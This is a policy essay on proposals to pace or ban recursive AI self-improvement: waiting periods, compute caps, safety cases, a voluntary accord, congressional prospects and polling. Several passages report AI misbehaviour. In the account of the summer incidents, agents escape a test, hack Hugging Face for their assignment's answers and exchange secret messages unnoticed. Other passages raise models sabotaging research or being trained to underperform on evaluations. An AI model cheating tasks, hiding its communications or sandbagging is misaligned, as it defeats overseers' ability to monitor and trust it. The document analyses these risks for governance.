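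### The AI Futures Project's estimates

Lifland estimated the delays using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. He assumed the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model. He calls the second assumption generous, since a law about "significantly greater" capabilities would not cover small improvements.

On these assumptions, the wait delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is presumably longer because by then more waits have accumulated and research depends more on the newest models. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, it would delay the first milestone by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4. Lifland stresses that all of these figures are medians of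 very wide distributions.

Anthropic's pretraining delay does much less. In Lifland's model, it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic keeps doing research in the meantime and can use what it learns in the postponed run. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose customers and prestige by releasing a product late even if the delay barely changes when the first dangerous model arrives.

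Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, about 2.6 times the length of the wait. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't. Their results fit Lifland's, but this is weak confirmation because any mistake in the shared model would affect both.

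*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, models AI as slow to develop research taste, here meaning the ability to judge which experimental measures reflect real progress, because such judgements are hard to check. Without a speed limit, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029, compared with the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. If research taste instead improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the model's date moves to June 2027. Changing this one assumption therefore shifts the date by 20 months, far more than any waiting period that Amodei or Anthropic has suggested.

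### Research compute caps

A cap would limit the computing power that a company uses to make AI more capable, whichever model does the work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Their example company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power, raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 percent, and does more safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year is enough, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

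The hard part is deciding which work counts toward the limit. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) count any work that helps capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This avoids the loophole that a broad exemption for safety research would create, but Anthropic's project on weak-to-strong supervision would presumably count toward the company's limit. Companies would report about every two weeks and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as harmless.

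Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers limits of this kind "fairly easy to game". Dean and Larsen list ways to cheat, such as doing research on computing power outside the logs or mislabelling it. They accept that their basic method would not withstand a determined company, but think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a company with a 15 percent cap might be using 21 percent.

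A cap set as a share also weakens as companies buy more chips. Both the AI Futures Project and ronbodkin assume that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year, which means that it multiplies by 2.8. A company that cut capability research from 64 to 15 percent would be back to its old amount after $t$ years, where

$$2.8^{\,t} = \frac{64}{15}, \quad \text{so} \quad t \approx 1.4$$

If the cap began in January 2027, research would return to its old level around the middle of 2028 and keep growing, though progress would still be slower than without a cap. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests avoiding this weakness by setting the cap at a fixed amount, either zero or 10 percent of what companies spend on computing at the end of 2026.

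Even a waiting period may need the same logs. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around nearly any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. To check whether a new model has been helping with research, an auditor has to know what all the chips are doing.

The AI Futures Project favours both caps on the computing power used for AI research and waits before new models can be used for it. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish in full, leaving 5 percent for everything else. The alternative was a wait, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The paper advised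 choosing one or the other. By late November, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026; the forum names of Lifland and Dean) had come to favour combining a cap with a wait if politics allowed. A cap slows research immediately, while a wait has more lasting benefits. They thought a cap alone was about as good as a wait alone, or slightly better, and would support whichever was more feasible.

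| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | From January 2027, for every improvement | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
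| 60-day wait | The AI Futures Project's model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 percent research compute cap | From January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

An economist has questioned how much of the benefit comes from slowing down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modelled a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. However, the regulator in Gan's model cannot delay any capability beyond a set deadline, so the model excludes the long delays that the AI Futures Project wants. Gan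 also assumes that more computing power produces more knowledge about safety, which may not be true if safety research is limited by a shortage of good ideas.

### Safety cases as the alternative

Amodei's fifth principle would block only models whose safety and security had not kept up. It resembles a system in which a company halts development unless auditors accept its safety case. At first glance, this is better than a cap, which slows harmless research along with dangerous research.

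Westover gives two main reasons for preferring a cap or a six-month wait at present. First, blocking dangerous models may come too late. He compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A company could also discover how to build a dangerous model without ever deploying one, and thieves could then steal the method. Second, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. The judgements would be subjective and the pressure to approve would be strong, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

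Anthropic relied on a staff survey to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold, which supports Westover's second reason. A cap doesn't require that kind of judgment, because an auditor can count chips without knowing whether a model is dangerous. Westover also thinks rivals and foreign governments are more likely to believe a company that slows down now than one that promises to stop later.

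His own organisation supports risk assessment in principle. In August, Lifland and colleagues called a well-run version the ideal system, and gave as an example a rule that companies must keep the existential risk they incur below 1 percent per month. They object that it takes a long time to prepare and is difficult to run competently. A cap is cruder, but a government could introduce one sooner.

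### Howard's rule for the leader

In June 2026 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, proposed a speed limit for whichever company has the top-ranked model. That company must not use the model to work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it (Howard, 2026). He argued that "by definition" the frontier would then not advance, and that no company could pull far ahead of the rest. Howard himself would rather open self-improvement to as many people as possible than slow it down. His point was that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start by restricting itself.

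The rule would probably slow the leader, but the frontier could still advance. The leader could continue its research with older models and human researchers. The second-place company could also use the leader's model to overtake it, and the restriction would then apply to the new leader instead. Two closely matched companies might take turns leading in this way indefinitely.

The rule would also reward a company for keeping its best model secret and letting a rival take first place in the public rankings. An inspector would therefore have to rank internal models as well. Giving "everyone else" access would also let many people use a dangerous model before anyone had tested it properly. Still, Howard's proposal exposes a gap in Anthropic's trial, which limits only what Anthropic does with the model. If Anthropic released a new model immediately, its competitors could use it for their research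 14 days before Anthropic did, unless its terms or safeguards prevented them. Amodei's proposed law would avoid this because it restricts what the model may be used for, no matter who uses it.

### Gaming the definition and helping incumbents

A waiting period requires deciding which models are "significantly" more capable. If a regulator drew the line at a five-point rise on some capability index, a company could train a series of models that each gain three points on the last and never have to wait.

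One answer is to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The second step in the series would then be six points up and would trigger the rule. annawang (2026) includes this test in a detailed design in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, along with a penalty for companies that wrongly claim a model is exempt. Before using any version of a covered model internally for anything but safety tests, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and wait a set number of days, perhaps starting at 10 and rising to 90. The company could keep training the same weights during the wait, because banning this would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The hash makes it hard to swap in a different model later, but somebody still has to measure capabilities, and a company could train a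 model to do badly on the chosen index.

Pachocki has suggested common limits based partly on a different metric, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. Developers would not cross the limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, though less than other measures. They point out that a company could stay within the limit by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, because it would predict ordinary text very badly. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture progress made after pretraining.

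Another worry, raised against Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture," is that a speed limit written by a leading company would protect leading companies. This seems mostly wrong for the waiting period, which would burden whoever has the most capable new model and might not apply at all to a company that was merely catching up with existing models. The worry applies more to a compute cap. If every company may use 15 percent of its compute for research, one with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much research. A start-up with no customers would also have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out, while an established company could use the rest to serve more users. Limiting the cap to frontier companies would spare small start-ups until they became serious competitors.

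### Too little, or a useful start?

Häggström says he is nearly speechless at how inadequate the 14-day wait is. He thinks a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever its rivals do. So he objects that Anthropic recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but adopts less than a quarter of that itself. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's good practices will draw other companies into a race to the top, but Mowshowitz, criticizing Anthropic more broadly, considers its idea of the top "woefully inadequate".

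The modelling mostly supports them on the length of the delay. Lifland wants a full pause but welcomes the trial as non-negligible and as practice for something longer. The practice has some value because Anthropic will have to decide which models count, separate safety work from capability work and stop its own staff from cheating, and a regulator would face the same problems.

A wait can also reduce risk in a way the estimated delays don't measure. Lifland and colleagues note that restricting AI research to older models postpones the point at which a model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its aims. During the wait, people can test the new model before it helps build the next one. Fourteen days may be enough to find obvious faults, but is less likely to reveal problems that appear only when many agents work together or when one works for weeks, which is why annawang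 would lengthen the wait as models improve.

Longer limits give China more time to catch up. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, so a cap that delayed them by a year could use up the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) replies that the more important American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. As AI does more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments. Chinese developers also learn a good deal from American models, so they would slow down somewhat too. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on export controls continuing to work, and a strict cap would, while it lasted, prevent companies from using much of the extra computing power for research.

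### The 2028 goal under a speed limit

A 90-day wait would hardly affect OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI finished the necessary model on 31 March, it could start using it for frontier research on 29 June. The wait might be shorter if OpenAI built the researcher from a model that had already completed the 90 days.

A compute cap would interfere more. Altman wanted OpenAI's automated researchers to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. If capability research were capped at 15 percent of a company's compute, a company that wanted 300,000 GPUs for it would need 2 million in total. OpenAI could still legally pursue its goal under the cap. It might buy enough chips to reach the planned scale, or it might build a system that qualified as an automated researcher but be able to run only a few copies of it.

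Amodei calls the waiting period a speed limit "to prevent full RSI", but the wait itself doesn't require a person to take part in the research. A model could build its successor alone, and the successor could sit idle for 90 days and then do the same, at a rate of up to four generations a year. The evaluators and the government, through its power to block training, would have to prevent that. Leicht calls pacing a practical way to ban "strong recursion", Dean W. Ball's term for the strongest version of RSI. That would be true of a limit on how much capabilities may rise in a given time, but the waiting period is a weaker limit because it only restricts when a model may start work.

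A speed limit postpones the conflict between the companies and the people who want to ban AI that improves AI. The delay may still be worthwhile if researchers use it to learn how to check what automated researchers are doing, or if governments use it to reach an agreement. Much would depend on the agency that sets the length of the wait. If it left the wait at 60 days, OpenAI could keep both its goal and its target date. If it kept extending the wait until somebody could show that the new model was safe, the speed limit would become a conditional ban and require the same evidence of safety that Westover thinks nobody can yet provide.

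## What would a ban cost politically, and have the public goals changed that?

Congress is unlikely to ban AI that improves AI while Donald Trump is president, because he opposes much milder limits and could veto a ban. The companies also have a great deal of money at stake, though less of it depends on automated research than the headline figures suggest. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but they prefer safety rules to a ban when pollsters offer both. OpenAI's target dates for automated researchers and Anthropic's published figures have probably helped both supporters and opponents of a ban a little, but the security incidents of summer 2026 seem to have influenced lawmakers more.

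### Money that depends on automated research

OpenAI announced its automated researcher alongside a plan to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing power, but most of that spending probably doesn't depend on the researcher. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives $1.4 trillion as the projected cost of owning and running roughly 30 gigawatts of data centres. Suppose OpenAI ran its automated researchers on 500,000 GPUs, within the range Altman mentioned, and each GPU needed 2 kilowatts including cooling and networking. They would use one gigawatt, which is a thirtieth of the plan, or about $47 billion. OpenAI could use the rest to serve customers and to train models designed by people.

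The link is closer for what Altman wants to build next. He hopes for an "AI factory" that adds a gigawatt of computing power every week, if revenue and confidence in the models grow enough. At the same price per gigawatt, it would cost about $2.4 trillion a year. Today's models could hardly earn that much, so investors would have to expect far more capable ones.

Anthropic's finances are easier to examine because the company has sold shares to the public. In June 2026, it confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document companies use to inform American investors about their business and risks. The full version became public in October. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, for about $81 billion. Its market value on the first day of trading was roughly $1.75 trillion.

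Anthropic's S-1 is apparently more direct about automated research than its public essays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", the stage at which models build and train models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't reach that stage. Anthropic's June essay had described closing the loop as only a possible outcome. Mowshowitz is a critic of the company, and "core" is his word. But if his reading is right, Anthropic has a goal much like OpenAI's and has told its investors so, without giving a date.

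A fear of losing to rivals is a reason not to stop alone, and a much weaker reason to oppose a ban that stops everyone. Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will slow down only together with the whole industry, apart from letting outside evaluators in. (Its later 14-day wait is a small exception.)

Anthropic might be able to justify its $1.75 trillion valuation even under a ban, because the growth investors expect need not come from models that build their own successors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the quarter before, and its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent. At that rate it takes in about $67 billion a year, so investors were paying about 26 times its annual revenue and nearly 240 times its operating profit. They must expect enormous growth. Suppose that Anthropic eventually kept 30 percent of its revenue as profit,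 and that investors then valued it at 20 times that profit. To be worth $1.75 trillion, it would need about $290 billion of revenue a year, a little over four times the current rate. Four more quarters of 45 percent growth would be enough. Growth that fast seldom lasts, but the company might also get there over several years by selling better models that people still had a large part in making.

A ban limited to full RSI might therefore leave most of Anthropic's value intact. The Sanders–Casar pause on training large models would threaten much more of it. Customers pay for Claude partly because it is better than the free Chinese models, and that advantage would shrink every month that Anthropic couldn't train a successor. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, or about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If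 a law kept those chips out of research, the company could use them to serve customers instead, but it would need many more customers.

Debt spreads the financial risk of a ban beyond shareholders. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026), Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The companies would still owe this money after a ban, so a sudden and broad one could hurt pension funds and banks that have never bought an AI company's shares, giving them a reason to lobby against it. The scope of the ban matters here too, because data centres could still earn money to repay lenders if they were allowed to keep answering customers' questions.

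### The White House Accord

The Trump administration's alternative to regulation is a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

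- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

None of this limits self-improvement. The dangers the accord names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they shouldn't. OpenAI could build its automated researcher, or even let a model train its successor alone, and still comply as long as it monitored the work and reported to its board. The monitoring would still be useful, since the first layer covers models in training and an outside auditor might notice if people were losing track of the research, but the auditor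 would have no power to stop the work.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories left open writing it into law later. They disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited Trump.

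*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November proposal for a law "regulatory capture". That charge would be hard to bring against the Sanders–Casar bill, under which the leading companies could be dissolved and their staff imprisoned. The administration's main argument against a ban is that China would gain an advantage. If the White House rejects a wait of 60 to 90 days that an AI company asked for, it is unlikely to accept a ban.

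On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. The change is mostly branding, but it could be a nuisance for people who want to ban superintelligence. A court would still apply whatever definition a bill contained, but in a campaign advertisement, a ban on superintelligence might sound like a ban on ordinary AI, such as the software that answers questions on a government website.

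### Prospects in Congress

Cappelletti reports that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on AI rules much less sweeping than the Sanders–Casar bill. A more willing Congress would still face Trump's veto. His term ends in January 2029, ten months after OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for an automated researcher. To override a veto, supporters need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats have far fewer seats than that. A federal ban could take effect before March 2028 only if Trump signed it or many Republicans voted to override his veto.

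Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence, and notes that the issue doesn't divide people neatly between left and right. Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, both campaign against data centres, and in September they attended the same AI conference. Possible 2028 presidential candidates have also hurried to publish plans for AI. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, announced his the day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Most of these plans are presumably milder than a ban, but they give lawmakers a reason to keep working on the subject after the current bills lapse.

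### Industry money in the midterms

Much of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says their main aims are to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. So the spending was mainly about ordinary regulation, and nobody needed to spend much against a ban because none was close to passing.

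The two largest AI political networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. One network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. The other, Public First, supports regulation, so the total includes money from both sides. The networks spent $21.3 million of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June.

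Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Leading the Future was more careful afterwards. By 26 October it had put only $7.4 million into general election races and still held $34 million. Sledge attributes the change in tactics to a backlash from both parties. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed still lost in November. Public First called these defeats "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

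Public First has an obvious interest in saying so, and candidates lose for many reasons unrelated to AI. The results are decent evidence that industry money can't reliably protect a candidate, but weak evidence that voters punish people for taking it. They are almost no evidence about a ban, since most of these races weren't about one. The industry could also spend far more if it felt threatened, since Anthropic alone took in $50.7 million of revenue about every seven hours in the third quarter.

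### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter about automated research. It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The number soon reached 1,171 and later passed 1,300.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that society may need "the option to buy time". The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but there is a real risk that it would outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together, so the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

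In the letter, the signers ask for a way to slow AI development, but they don't ask for it to be used. Some reporting blurred this difference. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described the signers as urging the government to slow development. Some of them do want that. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But the letter commits nobody to a slowdown, and someone who hoped never to need one could still sign it.

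This helps explain who signed the letter. The signatories include Pachocki, who leads the research behind OpenAI's automated researcher, along with Amodei, Clark and Kaplan of Anthropic and the chief scientist of Meta AI. They are building the technology they want the world to be able to slow down. That fits what several of them have written elsewhere, that each company will continue unless all of them can stop, though one could still call it hypocrisy. Their signatures also make the letter politically useful, because a senator who doubts that automated research is coming soon has to explain why the people in charge of it disagree.

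Few company employees have endorsed a ban by name. Cappelletti reports that "a number of" current employees signed a statement for the Sanders–Casar bill. One was Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. He thinks that an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course and that a ban on superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

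Others gave warnings that supporters of the bill could use. Common Dreams reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent but called the risk from present models low. Sanders cited such warnings as a reason for Congress to act. People who share Hubinger's estimate don't necessarily support a particular bill, though, and they disagree about whether a ban would lower the risk.

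### What voters want

Only one of the available polls asked about self-improvement, and it combined the topic with three others. *AI Principles* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters in February, asked whether people agreed that designers must not make AI systems able to "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction". About 76 percent agreed and 6 percent disagreed. But someone with no view on self-improvement could agree just because they don't want AI to control weapons of mass destruction. People also tend to agree with statements in polls, particularly when they hear no argument on the other side. Support for a ban on self-improvement alone could be well below 76 percent.

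The same survey included a separate question about prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Sixty-nine percent agreed, and about a quarter were unsure. Only 45 percent agreed strongly, compared with 62 percent on the question about weapons and self-improvement.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is more informative because respondents had to choose between two policies. One was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. The survey reached 1,007 likely voters online in June, before the summer's incidents. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. The ban was the same in both questions, so the milder alternative accounts for the 42-point drop in its support. The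 institute concludes that voters were rejecting a lack of regulation more than calling for a prohibition.

Pollsters found much the same after the incidents. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave American adults four options in September. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's 30 percent is higher than the 21 percent in June, but the questions and samples were too different to show that support for a halt grew over the summer.

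The best result for a ban comes from Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm that asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it, including majorities in both parties, and 25 percent opposed it. This is probably the same effect as in June, since respondents heard about a pause and a ban but had no milder bill to choose instead.

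Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the administration's main reason for not slowing down.

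| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Principles*, February | 1,004 likely voters | Must AI systems not be able to copy or improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction? | 76% agree, 6% disagree |
| *AI Principles*, February | Same | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
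| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on stronger AI, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September | More than 1,300 likely voters | Support the Sanders–Casar pause and ban? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | American adults | Which of four options for the pace of AI? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
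| AP-NORC, October | American adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

Support for slowing down crosses party lines but is stronger among Democrats. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats and only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A Republican senator who wants to defy Trump on a ban would find voters at home divided.

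Campaigners face a second problem because voters have other worries about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Many also fear for their jobs. A ban on self-improvement mainly addresses the danger from AI that people can't control. Its supporters may have to persuade voters that it would protect jobs too. It plausibly would, though indirectly, if it delayed more capable models.

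### Did the announcements entrench the work?

One view is that OpenAI made automated research harder to stop by announcing dates for it. The argument is that a company that names a date attracts investors who want the result and staff who want to build it, and other people come to see it as inevitable.

Anthropic's example counts against the part about investors. The company never announced a date, yet it has raised $141 billion and promised to spend several times that on computing power. Investors evidently didn't need a public deadline, because they could see the company's revenue and guess at the rest. A stated goal probably matters more to start-ups such as Recursive Superintelligence, which have little else to show investors.

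Selling shares to the public may entrench the work more than any announcement does. Many more people now lose money when Anthropic's prospects worsen, because its share price falls. Basu reports that Altman delayed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he thinks public shareholders would make such decisions harder. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, from private investors, who will also want a return.

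There is little evidence about how public goals affect hiring. A public goal presumably attracts people who share it and puts off people who don't, such as Coxon, who resigned. If many critics leave, the remaining staff will be more committed to the work and less likely to object to it.

The sense that AI's advance is inevitable seems to leave some people resigned and lead others to seek government action. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who answered the October poll, expects self-driving trucks to take his job and told the Associated Press that he can't do anything to control AI and that "it's going to evolve." The signers of the July letter held a similar belief, that automated research might be close, but concluded that the government should prepare a way to slow it down.

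### Did they make a ban more likely?

The opposite view is that the companies helped their opponents by giving them a deadline to act, figures on how much research AI already does, and admissions that the companies don't know how to automate AI research safely. If so, we would expect lawmakers who want a ban to be quoting the companies.

The Beijing scientists and ControlAI proposed bans in 2024, at least a year before OpenAI announced its target dates for automated AI researchers. Several of the bills in Congress came later, between July and September 2026.

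The first was a series of company statements about automated research. In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Amodei then asked for mandatory testing of frontier models for several dangers, including automated research and development. The employees' letter followed in July. The second was the security incidents. In July the public learned that more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. Meta and Anthropic soon disclosed incidents of their own.

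Lawmakers' explanations help to separate the two. On 3 September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, took most of its evidence from the incidents. It described how OpenAI's agents had sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, quoted three of them, and noted that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It didn't mention March 2028, the research intern or Anthropic's figures on code. The sponsors knew of the argument about automated research, because another of their press releases claimed that today's models can do it, but they seem to have thought that escaped agents would persuade more people.

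The sponsors did cite past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too dangerous, and presented the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise by then. OpenAI had partly kept its own in August, when it halted some of its work on Astra, though the sponsors complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps. Company statements therefore helped the case for a ban, but the useful ones were promises to stop. A company that publishes a safety framework to show that it needs no regulation may be giving its critics their best arguments.

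The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would measure self-improvement but forbid nothing, shows the reverse pattern. The office of Rep. George Whitesides first cited the companies' growing use of AI to run experiments, write code and drive research. It also cited the July breakout, but it called the bill a direct response to the employees' letter, so the companies' staff clearly influenced this bill.

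The White House, too, responded mainly to the incidents, and without them the accord might have been different or might not exist. Mascellino connects the accord's language about models that hack other systems to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three of the companies that signed it.

Two press releases and an accord are a small sample, and politicians don't always give their real reasons. Still, the evidence suggests that the incidents explain most of the timing and much of the force of the proposals to ban or pause. The proposals hardly mention OpenAI's target date. Campaigners may be missing an opportunity, since the date would give them a deadline and OpenAI could not easily call its own date alarmist.

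The companies' influence may have grown since September. When Casar took up the slogan "Ban RSI" in November, he was using the companies' term, which their statements had made familiar. Anthropic's S-1 gave him more to quote. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings are partly a defence against lawsuits, but lawmakers can still quote this one, and Anthropic can't disown it. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) shows how many warnings Anthropic wrote, putting the section on risks at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

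But the companies have also given lawmakers an alternative to a ban. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June and a waiting period in November, and both resemble the safety standards that beat a ban by 45 points in the June poll. A member of Congress worried about automated research can now support a plan from the head of a leading AI company, which is politically safer than supporting one that would put AI researchers in prison. The public goals and warnings have probably made some regulation of automated research more likely, but they may have made an outright ban less likely, because the worried voters and lawmakers it would need now have a milder choice.
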